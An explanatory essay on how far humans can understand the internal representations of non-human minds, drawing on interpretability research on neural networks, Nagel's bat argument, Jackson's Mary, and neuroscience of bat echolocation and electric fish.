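# How far humans can understand the internal representations of non-human minds

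## What does it mean to understand another system's internal representations?

An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something and that the system uses. Brains have such states, and on most accounts so do computer programs that recognise images or write text. Representations are harder to understand in animals that sense things people cannot, such as magnetic fields, and in artificial neural networks, whose internal states are long lists of numbers that no human perceives or thinks with. How far people can understand these states depends partly on what "understand" means, because the word covers several different achievements.

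### Representation and use

Some researchers define representation less strictly. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how the three fields use the word and doubt that even they would all accept any one definition. In the loosest sense, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a heart rate represents excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, to be in a format that later stages of processing could read, or both. The strictest sense requires that later processing actually use the information.

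A state can be a representation in one of these senses but not in another. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to tell a cup from a shoe, but in a format so tangled that a simple readout cannot extract it until the rest of the visual system has reworked it. A state can also carry relevant information that is easy to read and still affect nothing. We want to know both what an unfamiliar mind's states mean and what they do, so here a state counts as a representation only if it carries information and the system uses that information. A system's internal code is the scheme by which its states carry information and affect what it does next.

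Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also require that the state be able to misrepresent, since a state that could never be wrong would hardly represent the world at all. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes this, arguing that criteria for identifying representations do not need it. The dispute matters little here, though errors often help show what a state represents.

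Researchers show that a system uses a state by changing that state and measuring what follows. Baker and colleagues give the example of the fusiform face area, a patch of the human brain whose activity carries information about faces. That correlation alone doesn't show that the brain uses the activity. But electrical stimulation of the area makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Such experiments are imprecise in a brain because they usually affect a whole region at once. In an artificial network, the experimenter can set a single number to any value and leave the rest alone.

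### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a large set of connected simple mathematical operations, loosely based on the brain. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In one common design, it then passes on the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the previous layer's output. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one point in this process, such as the outputs of one layer.

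A toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows how such numbers can represent something. The inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ stand for four objects, and the network has to work out whether the first two match in the same way as the last two: both pairs alike, or both pairs unlike. Two neurons in its first layer compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1).$$

If the first two objects are the same, both neurons output zero. If they differ, exactly one neuron outputs a positive value. Each neuron also outputs zero for some pairs that differ, so only the two together represent sameness.

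A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, such a model can have billions or even trillions of parameters, the numbers that describe its internal connections. Training starts with random values for these parameters, and after each attempt to predict the next word, a separate algorithm adjusts them to make the correct word slightly more likely. Because no engineer wrote the resulting internal code, researchers have to discover it, much as they would in an animal.

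Studying the text a model writes, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models produce before they answer, is different from studying its internal states. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, calls this reasoning "another output of the neural network" and says that studies have found it not totally faithful to the processing inside. He reduces the study of internal states to asking what information they contain and what the network uses it for.

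### A robot with a magnetic sense

An invented robot is small enough to show what answers to Bau's questions would look like, and what else one might want. The robot senses the Earth's magnetic field. When someone sets it down and switches it on, it measures the angle $\theta$ between its nose and magnetic north, counting clockwise, and stores this as the heading it will keep. It stores the angle as two numbers, the cosine and the sine:

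$$(c, s) = (\cos\theta,\; \sin\theta).$$

A heading of 60 degrees becomes (0.5, 0.87), and 180 degrees becomes (−1, 0). An advantage over storing the plain angle is that headings in nearly the same direction, such as 359 degrees and 1 degree, have nearly the same pairs, even though 359 and 1 are far apart as numbers. If a bump knocks the robot off course, it takes a new reading and turns until the reading matches the stored pair.

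Suppose an engineer must understand this robot without its blueprints. She has no magnetic sense, but she has a compass, a protractor, a log of every number in the robot's memory, and a way to overwrite any of those numbers. She might achieve five things: identifying the state, decoding it, explaining the mechanism that uses it, grasping the concept well enough to apply it to new cases, and acquiring native competence. These are working distinctions for this discussion, not an established taxonomy, and they need not always come in this order.

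Identification means being able to locate, detect and manipulate a representation, whether or not one knows its meaning. The engineer starts the robot in many different directions and notices two memory cells whose values depend on how she set it down and then stay fixed while it drives. When she changes them, the robot goes somewhere else. She can now find the state and reproduce its effects, but she may not know that it has to do with direction. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) base their proposal in *Xeno-Interpretability* on this difference between identifying a representation and understanding it, because they suspect that humans may never understand some states of language models. They call these states xeno-representations, by which they mean distinctions that a model uses and for which humans have no adequate concept.

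Decoding a system's internal state means working out, from outside, what the state carries information about. For example, an engineer can set a robot down at 0, 30, 60 degrees and so on, and plot the two numbers it stores at each heading. The points fall on a circle, and their positions on it match the compass headings. She needs both numbers, the cosine and sine of the heading, because a cosine of 0.5 fits both 60 and 300 degrees and only the sign of the sine tells them apart. With a neural network, researchers often do the equivalent with a probe, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes as a simple, usually linear function trained to predict some human-interpretable property from the activations.

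The engineer still has to work out which north the 60 degrees is measured from. If she works where magnetic north and geographic north coincide, the pair tracks both equally well. This is a small case of the problem that philosophers call the theory of content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) puts it as the question of what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or "*cat-shaped things*". The engineer can settle her case by holding a magnet near the robot, which shifts magnetic north but not geographic north, and checking whether the pair changes. If it does, she can describe what the pair stands for using a concept people already have, "heading relative to magnetic north". This step is interpretation, and it can be harder in other cases. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark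 spots and drives the frog to snap at prey, but still debate what exactly its activity represents.

Suppose the robot also copies its heading into a maintenance record that the steering never reads. The engineer's formula would recover the heading perfectly from that copy. She can distinguish the copy from the pair that steers only by intervening. Writing (−1, 0) into the pair should turn the robot to 180 degrees, while writing it into the record should have no effect. Similarly, a probe's success on a network does not establish that the network uses what the probe found. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires more of an intervention than an immediate effect. The edit should produce the intended sequence of events, leave unrelated states intact, and have effects distinguishable from those of a random edit or no edit.

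### From decoding to explanation

So far the engineer knows what the pair carries and that it matters, but not how it turns the wheels. Suppose that she traces the steering circuit. With the robot's current direction at angle $\psi$, the fresh reading is $(c', s') = (\cos\psi, \sin\psi)$, and the circuit computes

$$t = s\,c' - c\,s' = \sin(\theta - \psi).$$

The robot turns clockwise when $t$ is positive and anticlockwise when $t$ is negative, and it stops turning when $t$ is zero. If the robot faces 60 degrees and she writes (−1, 0) into the stored pair, $t$ is 0 × 0.5 − (−1) × 0.87 = 0.87, so the robot turns clockwise until it faces 180 degrees, where $t$ is zero.

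This lets her make predictions that she could not make from the decoding alone. If the robot is facing due north when she writes (−1, 0), then $t$ is already zero, and the robot will not turn until something nudges it. Someone who had only the decoding would have wrongly predicted a turn to 180 degrees.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this kind of account "explaining why by explaining how", a phrase from the philosophy of science. Such an account follows the causal chain from start to finish without gaps. They also distinguish explanations that produce the same outputs as the system from those that go through the same intermediate steps. A rival theory of the robot might hold that it works out both angles, subtracts one from the other and turns the shorter way. That theory nearly always predicts the final direction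 correctly, but the robot does no such subtraction. Faithfulness is the degree to which a description matches what the internal state carries and does, so predicting behaviour well is not enough to establish it.

Someone who grasps the concept can apply it to cases that nobody has tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. The engineer can likewise predict that near a steel bridge that twists the local field 30 degrees clockwise, a robot with (0.5, 0.87) in memory will settle at 90 degrees from undisturbed magnetic north, although the stored pair has not changed. She can also predict that the robot will have no heading to measure at the magnetic pole, where the field points straight down. If a later model spreads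 its heading over eight numbers, each peaking at one compass point, she can recognise the same quantity in a different code.

Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of. Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, among others, hold that it involves abilities beyond believing true things, while Kareem Khalifa calls these abilities "especially unspecial". Philosophers also disagree about what it is to have a concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), one camp holds that concepts are abilities, so having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, and a third view is that they are abstract objects. The ladder uses the ability as a test, and all of these camps could accept the result as evidence.

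The engineer lacks native competence, which is the ability to perceive, think or act with a code as its owner does. The magnetic field acts on the robot's sensor, and the resulting numbers drive its motors, while she has to look at a compass needle and do trigonometry. Lacking the robot's sense has not kept her from anything else on the ladder, because the field moves a needle as readily as it affects the robot, and the rest is arithmetic and experiment. Whether she still misses something about the representation itself is a version of the question that the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked about bats.

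### Why an internal code is not yet a language

The robot's steering circuit responds to the pair of numbers because of how the parts connect, not because anyone is using the numbers to communicate, so the engineer who understands them has not learned a language. On David Lewis's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* summarises it, a language is a pairing of sentences with meanings that a community adopts by convention, and a convention is an arbitrary but mutually beneficial solution to a coordination problem. The robot's code is arbitrary, since the sine could as well have come first, but there is no community to adopt it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that single individuals form conventions with themselves over time, including conventions of meaning that help their memory, so a stored heading might count as a message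 from the robot to its later self. It is doubtful that this argument extends to robots, and even if it does, the convention would not be a public one that others could join. The "language of thought" hypothesis holds that thinking itself runs on word-like symbols with a grammar, but such an internal system would still lack many properties of a natural language. The engineer therefore has no speakers to question and has to work from causes and effects.

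### What the small example leaves open

The robot's code was easy to interpret because it relied on two numbers and a concept that sailors have used for centuries. Large networks have neither advantage, although researchers have excellent access to them. Geiger and colleagues ask readers to imagine being able to record and alter every detail of a working brain, and note that many authors have expected good explanations to remain far off even then. Researchers already have roughly that access to artificial networks. They can read out every parameter and activation, but, as Quanta Magazine remarks, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation".

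This is hard partly because trained networks rarely store a quantity in one place. When Geiger and other researchers trained a network to compare pairs, they found no set of neurons that corresponded directly to "these two are the same". They found the variable only after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activations. The engineer would face a similar problem if the robot's heading were mixed with dozens of other quantities across a thousand memory cells. Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers switched off part of a model and other components took over its function, so an experimenter who saw no change in behaviour might wrongly conclude that the part had been doing nothing.

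Unfamiliar concepts may be a harder problem than size. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke allows that there are concepts humans may never acquire because of their intellectual limitations, and nothing guarantees that a network trained to predict text will use only concepts humans can acquire. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise to new data. They argue that the detailed study of network mechanisms can succeed only if this conjecture is true. How far people can understand a large system with unfamiliar concepts is thus an open question, and partly an empirical one.

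## Must one share another creature's experience to understand its representations?

The engineer did not need a magnetic sense to work out how the magnetic robot steers. But the robot presumably feels nothing, whereas a bat probably feels something when an echo comes back from a moth. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about what people miss because they cannot hear as a bat hears. If people do miss something, it might be part of the bat's representations or only part of its experience.

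### Nagel's argument

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, starts from the definition that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Nagel calls this the subjective character of experience. "What it is like to be a bat" means how things are for the bat, not what they resemble in human life.

Nagel next argues that an account of what a mental state does cannot capture the subjective character of experience, because the same account could be true of a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing. He allows that such a robot may be impossible, but he thinks nobody could discover that just by analysing the concept of experience.

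Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" uses bats as its example because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, but their main sense is foreign to us. Most bats send out rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and their brains correlate these with the echoes. This lets them distinguish distances, sizes, shapes, movements and textures about as precisely as people do by sight.

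Nagel argues that he can't learn what it is like for a bat to be a bat by imagining that he has webbed arms and poor eyesight, catches insects in his mouth in the evening and spends the day hanging upside down in an attic. This tells him only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat. His imagination draws on his own experience, and he sees no way to add to, subtract from or modify that experience to produce the bat's. Even if he were slowly turning into a bat, nothing in his present make-up would let him imagine the later stages. He can form only a schematic idea of the bat's experience, in which sonar is some form of three-dimensional forward perception and bats feel some version of hunger and fear.

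The general argument is that facts about what an experience is like are tied to a particular point of view. That point of view need not belong to one individual, since people can often take up each other's, but they must be similar enough to do so. Science usually progresses by moving away from any such viewpoint. A Martian without vision could understand lightning, because lightning exists apart from how it looks to people. An experience does not seem to exist apart from a viewpoint in this way, and it is hard to say what would remain of being a bat without the bat's viewpoint. So an objective description, which beings with quite different senses could understand, seems to move away from the experience it was supposed to explain.

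### How far the conclusion reaches

In the essay, Nagel claims that nobody yet has any idea how physicalism, the view that mental states are states of the body, could be true, but he says it would be a mistake to infer that it is false. He compares our position to that of someone who knows nothing of metamorphosis, opens a sealed safe that held a caterpillar, and finds a butterfly. That person has reason to believe that the caterpillar became the butterfly, but doesn't understand how. Nagel (2024) goes further in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, a book that reprints the essay, and writes that the reality of consciousness implies that the physical sciences describe nature incompletely.

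Nagel thought that someone with a rough grasp of a bat's viewpoint could form a rough conception of its experience. In a footnote to the original essay, he points out that blind people detect nearby objects with vocal clicks or taps of a cane, and that anyone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's finer sonar. In 2024, Carolyn Ristau described him as holding that people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. Nagel replied that she had seriously misrepresented him, and that the discoveries she reported were exactly the kind he had envisioned.

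Nagel writes in the essay that human scientists face "no comparable imaginative obstacles" in learning about the bat's nervous system, and that intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will. His argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that people can find out which of a bat's neurons respond to which echoes, or what the bat does as a result.

Nagel ends the essay by proposing an "objective phenomenology." Phenomenology is the description of experience as its subject has it, and at present people can think about it only by using their imagination. An objective version would describe at least part of an experience in terms that beings incapable of having it could understand. Nagel would begin with humans, for instance by developing concepts for explaining sight to someone blind from birth. Loose analogies, such as comparing red to the sound of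 a trumpet, are of little use, but he thinks the structure of perception may be easier to convey. One could tell the blind person that orange lies between red and yellow, or that the hues form a closed circle, much like the robot's headings. Nagel expects even this method to reach a limit eventually.

In *Feeling Like a Bat*, Marchesini interprets Nagel as leaving people only two ways to approach a bat, describing its behaviour from outside or projecting human experience onto it. But Nagel's proposal for an objective phenomenology seems to be an attempt at a third way.

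### What neuroscience can say about a bat's point of view

Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, replies to Nagel that objective research brings people closer to a creature's subjective experience, not further from it as he expected. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, a detailed critique of her work, explains how this can happen. Some findings rule out possible features of experience. Monkeys do not detect infrared light, so it cannot affect how things look to them. Research can also show what an experience probably includes, since an animal that can tell red from green presumably experiences the two colours differently. Researchers can establish both kinds of fact without imagining the animal's experience.

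Akins then uses the neuroscience of sonar to argue for a bolder claim, that there may be nothing it is like to be a bat. She imagines a "wingflapper", a pilot inside the bat who reads dials and flies accordingly. The dials show information such as the target's range and direction and the bat's own speed, and each stands for a region of the auditory cortex that processes it. But the bat doesn't need a pilot, because a fairly simple control system could connect the dials to the wings. One rule, for example, could trigger a sharp upward turn when something large looms ahead. The bat also seems to drop information it no longer needs as a hunt proceeds, and just before capture it probably has little more than the target's precise range. Akins concludes that the bat's sonar probably does not present it with a world of objects. If so, it has no objects to perceive in a batlike way, and it may have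 no point of view at all.

Akins's critic thinks the evidence makes it likely that bats do keep track of objects. Simple inputs can combine into complex representations at later stages, and many neurons in human hearing and vision also respond only to simple properties. When a moth escapes at the last moment, the bat keeps up the pursuit or goes back one phase, apparently remembering that the moth is near. A creature following a fixed routine would start searching from scratch. Bats that meet a new obstacle in a flight corridor change their flight and their calls, and the reaction fades with time, presumably because they have updated a map of the place. Bats also get information from sight, and partly deafened bats of the species Akins discusses can use it to avoid strings 2 millimetres thick in dim light. Akins herself concedes that bats adapt to the situation at hand.

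Her more modest claim survives the criticism. The two sides disagree about what information the bat keeps, how the bat combines it and what the bat uses it for. They settle such questions by experiment, although none of them can hear as a bat does. *Strong Neurophilosophy* treats this part of the programme as close to Nagel's own objective phenomenology, and as so uncontroversial that it is almost trivial.

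In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) takes up Akins's argument and shifts the burden of proof to Nagel. He argues that much of what it is like to be something concerns information, such as how opaque objects hide what is behind them or how distant ones are fuzzy, and that research can determine these details. He challenges Nagel to name any interesting subjective fact that research could not eventually determine.

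Dennett also questions whether a bat must have a single point of view. During the Manhattan Project, thousands of workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant made timely adjustments to a complex process without knowing that they were enriching uranium. Parts of a bat's brain could likewise control its flight without any awareness of the overall task. What goes on in any brain could be described in many parallel ways, each from the vantage point of a different region. In people, the account they give when asked takes precedence, but bats give no such account. Dennett does not infer that bats lack experience, since sonar signals might also feed some higher level of processing. He thinks outside observation can settle whether the signals do this, and therefore whether it is like anything to be a bat.

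Nagel can answer that a list of everything a bat discriminates would also fit a creature that felt nothing. Akins (1993), in *A bat without qualities?*, discusses a similar intuition, that science might reveal the structure of experience but leave out its "tone or shading", and replies that nobody can tell in advance what science will reveal. Neither side has a decisive argument about whether science would leave something out. But a complete account of what the bat can tell apart and how it uses the differences would already cover its representations, even if it left out how the bat's experience feels.

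### What Mary lacks

Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment separates information from experience more cleanly than the bat example does. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has used black-and-white books and television to learn every physical fact about colour vision, including what light does to the eye, what the brain does next and why people call the sky blue. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued that she learns something new, what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up this conclusion, but the argument is still standard.

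A piece of elementary colour science shows how much Mary can do before she leaves. Daylight colour vision depends on three types of light-sensitive cell in the eye, called cones. If a light has power $E(\lambda)$ at wavelength $\lambda$, and cones of type $i$ have sensitivity $s_i(\lambda)$, then their response depends on

$$r_i = \int E(\lambda)\, s_i(\lambda)\, d\lambda, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3.$$

Two lights that produce the same responses in the three types of cone look the same under the same viewing conditions, even if one is a pure yellow and the other a mixture of red and green. Mary can therefore calculate which lamps people will fail to tell apart, and which additional lamps someone missing one type of cone will confuse. She has decoded this stage of the system and can explain its errors without having seen a colour.

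Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied to Jackson that Mary gains an ability and no new information. On their account, knowing what it is like to see red is just being able to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, and it differs from knowing facts about red much as knowing how to ride a bicycle differs from knowing facts about bicycles. Earl Conee objected that someone can know what an experience is like without being able to imagine it. A person with no visual imagination who is staring at a ripe tomato seems to know what red looks like at that moment. Dennett distrusts the thought experiment itself. He suspects that readers who feel sure Mary would be surprised have imagined her knowing a great deal, when the story says that she knows everything.

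These positions have similar consequences for someone who can decode a code but cannot use it. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, Mary lacks only something close to native competence. If Jackson's original argument is right, she also doesn't know a fact about what seeing red is like. On either view, she knows what information the states of a visual system carry and what those states do, because the thought experiment assumes this knowledge from the start.

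Unlike Mary, real scientists have to discover how colour vision works, and being unable to see colour could make that harder. A colleague with colour vision can notice a strange visual effect just by looking, whereas Mary would have to think of the experiment that reveals it. Being able to use a code oneself might thus help people discover how it works, even if they do not need that ability to understand the result.

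### Truths that might be closed to human minds

Nagel goes further than his claim about bats and suggests that there may be facts humans could never comprehend, even if the species lasted forever, because human minds cannot operate with the necessary concepts. These differ from facts that people could grasp but have not discovered yet. For example, if the Black Death had killed everyone, nobody would have discovered the transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, but Georg Cantor later showed that humans can grasp them.

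Colin McGinn developed a similar idea in the late 1980s under the name cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so it would be odd if human minds had no limits. McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People know experience through introspection and the brain through observation, but neither method acquaints them with both. He argues that the concepts they introduce to explain their observations of the brain will never capture the property that connects it to experience. That property need not be mysterious in itself, and another kind of mind might grasp it easily.

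The main objection, made by Dennett among others, is that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey cannot even ask a question about electrons, whereas people can ask how the brain produces experience and can keep building new concepts through language and mathematics. This does not refute McGinn, because someone can understand a question and still be unable to understand its answer. But it does mean that a general argument about the limits of minds is not enough to show that any particular truth is beyond human understanding.

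In *Bat Science*, McGinn sets out an empiricist view on which people can fully know a kind of experience only by having it. On this view, people could not have a complete science of an animal whose psychology differs radically from theirs, such as a bat, and a highly intelligent but deaf octopus could not have a complete science of people. But in *On Not Knowing What it is Like*, McGinn points out that people who lack direct acquaintance with a bat's experience might still be able to infer its character.

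Closure would threaten the understanding of representations more directly than Nagel's argument does. If a state carried information about something humans could not conceive of, no human could say what the state represented. Humans might still be able to identify the state, as the engineer identified the robot's memory cells before she decoded them.

### People who acquire part of a foreign sense

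Humans can acquire something like a bat's or a robot's sense, so it is possible to test whether having a sense helps people understand it. Many people may already echolocate a little. In *Human Echolocation*, Schwitzgebel and Gordon argue that ordinary sighted people hear walls and objects by echo all the time and mostly don't realise it. They invite readers to hold a book open, read a sentence aloud, then pull the book away and listen for the empty space in front of them.

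Lore Thaler's team at Durham University spent several weeks teaching blind and sighted adults to echolocate with mouth clicks. Both groups became better at judging the size and orientation of objects and at finding their way through simulated spaces.

Blind people who could sense obstacles often described a feeling on the face, and the ability became known as "facial vision". In the 1940s, Karl Dallenbach's group at Cornell University asked blind people and blindfolded sighted people to walk towards a wall. The participants could still detect the wall with their faces covered, but not with their ears blocked. Some people with the ability had therefore been wrong about which sense it relied on, and the researchers did not need to be good at echolocation themselves to discover this.

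Sensory substitution devices feed information that normally arrives through one sense into another. In the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita's group built a chair with a grid of vibrating points in its back, which reproduced the image from a television camera as a pattern on the sitter's skin. With training, blind users learned to recognise objects from these patterns. Those who controlled the camera themselves came to perceive the objects as in front of them rather than as sensations on their backs.

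A belt built by Peter König's group at the University of Osnabrück comes closest to the robot's magnetic sense. It has small motors around the waist, and only the one nearest to north vibrates. Volunteers wore it in daily life for several weeks. Some reported that they became less aware of the buzzing and gained a new sense of how places lay in relation to one another, while others noticed much less change. The early trials were small and their most striking results are self-reports, so they are weak evidence for a new kind of experience.

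The engineers who designed the code for the chair and the belt knew it in full before anyone felt a vibration. Users learned to act on the signal quickly and without calculating, and could report how that felt, but they did not gain a better account of the code than the engineers had. None of these studies was designed to compare users' understanding with that of outsiders, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that using a code well and knowing how it works are separate achievements. Belt wearers also do not learn what a magnetic sense is like for an animal that has one, because they feel north through human skin.

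### Does the argument carry over to representations?

Nagel's argument applies only to things tied to a point of view. Experience is plausibly one of these, since he defines it by how things are for the creature that has it. Representations are not, because an outsider can find out what information a state carries and how the system uses it.

Some philosophers would reject such a clean separation between representation and experience. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye explain conscious experience in terms of what it represents. If they are right, someone who worked out a bat's representations would also understand much of its experience. Others think instead that certain mental states represent what they do because of how they feel. If so, an outsider who had traced every cause and effect might still miss part of what a conscious state represents. This limit would apply only to conscious states,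 and it would not prevent researchers from locating them, changing them or predicting what the animal will do.

Nagel thinks his Martian could understand a rainbow as a physical phenomenon but never the human concept of a rainbow. But it may be able to understand part of that concept. A rainbow is a continuous spread of wavelengths in which people see distinct bands, and the Martian could work out where the bands lie by testing which wavelengths people group together. Similarly, some bats choose their prey by how fast an insect beats its wings. People do not ordinarily hear this in an echo, but they easily understand what a wingbeat rate is. Categories that match no human concept and that no short description captures would be harder to understand, and a system that feels nothing could have them too.

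## What has been decoded from animals whose senses differ from ours?

Neuroscientists have worked out parts of the internal codes of animals that hunt by echo or sense electric fields. They usually start by recording the brief electrical pulses (spikes) that a neuron fires while they vary one property of the stimulus, such as the pitch of a tone. They then plot the neuron's average response to each value, which gives a tuning curve. Next, they propose a circuit that would produce such curves and test it by silencing or stimulating some of its neurons.

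### How neurons in a bat's brain represent distance

A bat that calls towards an insect hears the echo after a delay that depends on the insect's distance. The sound covers the distance $d$ twice, so if it travels at speed $c$, the delay is

$$\tau = \frac{2d}{c}.$$

Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so an echo from a target 1 metre away returns after 2/343 seconds, or about 5.8 milliseconds. Each additional millisecond of delay means the target is about 17 centimetres further away.

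In the late 1970s, Nobuo Suga and William O'Neill found neurons in the cortex of the mustached bat that respond to particular delays between call and echo. Suga describes how they work in *Principles of Auditory Information-Processing Derived from Neuroethology* (1989). The bat's call contains four harmonics, which are tones at multiples of the lowest frequency. Each harmonic consists of a long steady tone followed by a short downward sweep. The sweep is suited to measuring distance, and the steady tone is suited to measuring speed, because movement towards a target raises the pitch of the echo (by about 1 kilohertz for every 2.8 metres per second, for a 61-kilohertz tone).

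The delay neurons respond weakly to any one sweep played alone. They respond strongly when the sweep of the lowest harmonic comes first and the sweep of a higher harmonic follows after the right delay. In a real hunt, the first sound is the bat's own call and the second is the echo. Circuits at earlier stages of the auditory system hold back the signal from the call by a fixed time, so that it reaches the neuron together with an echo that has the matching delay. If $x(t)$ is the signal from the call, $y(t)$ the signal from the echo, and $D$ the time by which the circuit holds back the call, then an idealised version of the neuron's response is

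$$r_D \propto \int x(t-D)\,y(t)\,dt.$$

If the echo is a delayed copy of the call, this is largest when the delay equals $D$. A neuron with a $D$ of 5.8 milliseconds therefore responds best to a target 1 metre away.

Suga found that these neurons are arranged across the cortex in order of their best delays, from 0.4 to 18 milliseconds. By the formula, these delays correspond to distances from 7 to 310 centimetres. Two other areas contain similar maps that reach only 140 and 80 centimetres, and Suga did not know why the bat has all three.

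Other bats also have delay neurons. *Representation of three-dimensional space in the auditory cortex of the echolocating bat* reports recordings from three bats of the species *Phyllostomus discolor*. Of 95 recorded units (single neurons or small clusters), 67 responded more strongly to a call paired with an echo than to either sound alone. Their median best delay was 7 milliseconds, which corresponds to a distance of 1.2 metres, and best delays again increased steadily along the cortex. When several echoes return from one call, delay neurons in *Carollia perspicillata* respond mainly to the first, according to *First come, first served*, whereas those of the big brown bat may be able to represent several objects at once.

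Most of these experiments used synthetic sounds and bats that could not move, which might have given a misleading picture. In *Carollia* bats, *Temporal tuning in the bat auditory cortex is sharper* found more precise tuning with a recording of the calls and echoes from a bat swinging towards a wall than with artificial call-echo pairs. *Dynamic representation of 3D auditory space in the midbrain* reports the first delay-tuned responses to echoes from real objects in freely flying bats, so delay tuning isn't just a product of artificial conditions.

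None of this shows that the bats use the neurons to judge delay. In 1991, Hiroshi Riquimaroux, Stephen Gaioni and Suga trained mustached bats to detect small changes in either the delay or the frequency of an echo, then temporarily silenced parts of the cortex with a drug. Silencing the delay area impaired only the delay task, and silencing an area that represents frequency impaired only the frequency task.

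In ordinary air, an echo's delay increases with the target's distance, so it might be unclear whether a bat represents distance or only delay. Eran Amichai and Yossi Yovel separated the two in 2021 by flying bats in air mixed with helium, in which sound travels faster. If sound travelled 10% faster, a target at 1 metre would return an echo after 5.3 milliseconds, the same delay as from a target at 91 centimetres in ordinary air. The bats judged targets to be closer than they were, even bats raised in the mixture. Their judgements follow the delay, which they treat as a distance by assuming a fixed speed of sound.

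The delay map does not fully explain how precisely bats judge distance. Bats can distinguish distances that differ by less than a centimetre, or about 60 microseconds of echo delay, while a single cortical neuron responds to a much wider range of delays. Acoustics Today (2017) calls this discrepancy "striking" and reports that big brown bats detected changes of a small fraction of a microsecond under some conditions. Many broadly tuned neurons together can carry a more precise estimate than one alone, but it is unclear whether this accounts for all of the bats' precision, so the map may be only part of their code for distance.

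### An electric sense

Weakly electric fish are a stronger test, because people can learn to echolocate a little but have nothing like an electric sense. These fish generate an electric field with an organ in the tail and sense it with receptors in the skin (Soh and Kim, 2016, *Modeling jamming avoidance of weakly electric fish*). Nearby objects distort the field, and the fish detect the distortions. Another fish's field interferes with this sense if its frequency is similar.

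Fish of the genus *Eigenmannia* deal with the interference by moving their frequencies apart, which researchers call the jamming avoidance response. *A model for studying the energetics of sustained high frequency firing* reports that the fish with the higher frequency raises it by about 5 to 10 hertz and the other lowers its own by a similar amount. A fish at 400 hertz should therefore lower its frequency if its neighbour is at 404 hertz and raise it if its neighbour is at 396. In both cases the two fields drift in and out of step four times a second, so the fish cannot choose the right direction from this beat rate alone.

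A little trigonometry shows what other information is available. Suppose that at some patch of skin the fish's own field has amplitude 1 and frequency $f$, and the neighbour's field has a much smaller amplitude $a$ and frequency $f + \Delta$. Their sum is approximately a wave of frequency $f$ whose amplitude and phase slowly change:

$$\text{amplitude} \approx 1 + a\cos(2\pi\Delta t), \qquad \text{phase} \approx a\sin(2\pi\Delta t).$$

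If the neighbour's frequency is higher, $\Delta$ is positive, and the combined wave runs ahead of the fish's own wave while its amplitude falls. If the neighbour's frequency is lower, the combined wave runs ahead while its amplitude rises. The fish can therefore find the sign of $\Delta$ by tracking amplitude and phase together.

The fish determines whether a wave is running ahead by comparing the signals at different patches of its skin. Walter Heiligenberg and his colleagues at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography showed that it does not use its brain's own command signal for this. They silenced the fish's discharge with a drug and replaced it with an artificial one, and the brain still shifted its rhythm in the right direction relative to the artificial signal. But when they sent the artificial and jamming signals through the same electrodes, so that every patch of skin received the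 same mixture, the fish could no longer tell which way to shift. Normally, the neighbour's field contributes more at some patches than at others, so the timing differs between them. Some pairs of patches indicate the wrong direction, but patches with larger changes in amplitude have more influence on the outcome.

Heiligenberg's group then traced the computation by recording from one stage of the brain after another. One type of receptor fires once in each cycle of the wave, marking its timing, while another fires more often as the amplitude grows. The hindbrain keeps the two kinds of information apart. In the midbrain, some neurons compare the timing at different patches of skin, and others combine the result with the change in amplitude. Some of these respond mainly when the neighbour's frequency is higher, and others when it is lower. Further along the pathway, the researchers found one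 site where chemical stimulation raised the fish's frequency and another where stimulation lowered it. These sites act on a network that adjusts the pacemaker nucleus. *A JAR of Chirps* (Field, Petersen and colleagues, 2019) describes this nucleus as the cluster of cells that sets the rate of the discharge.

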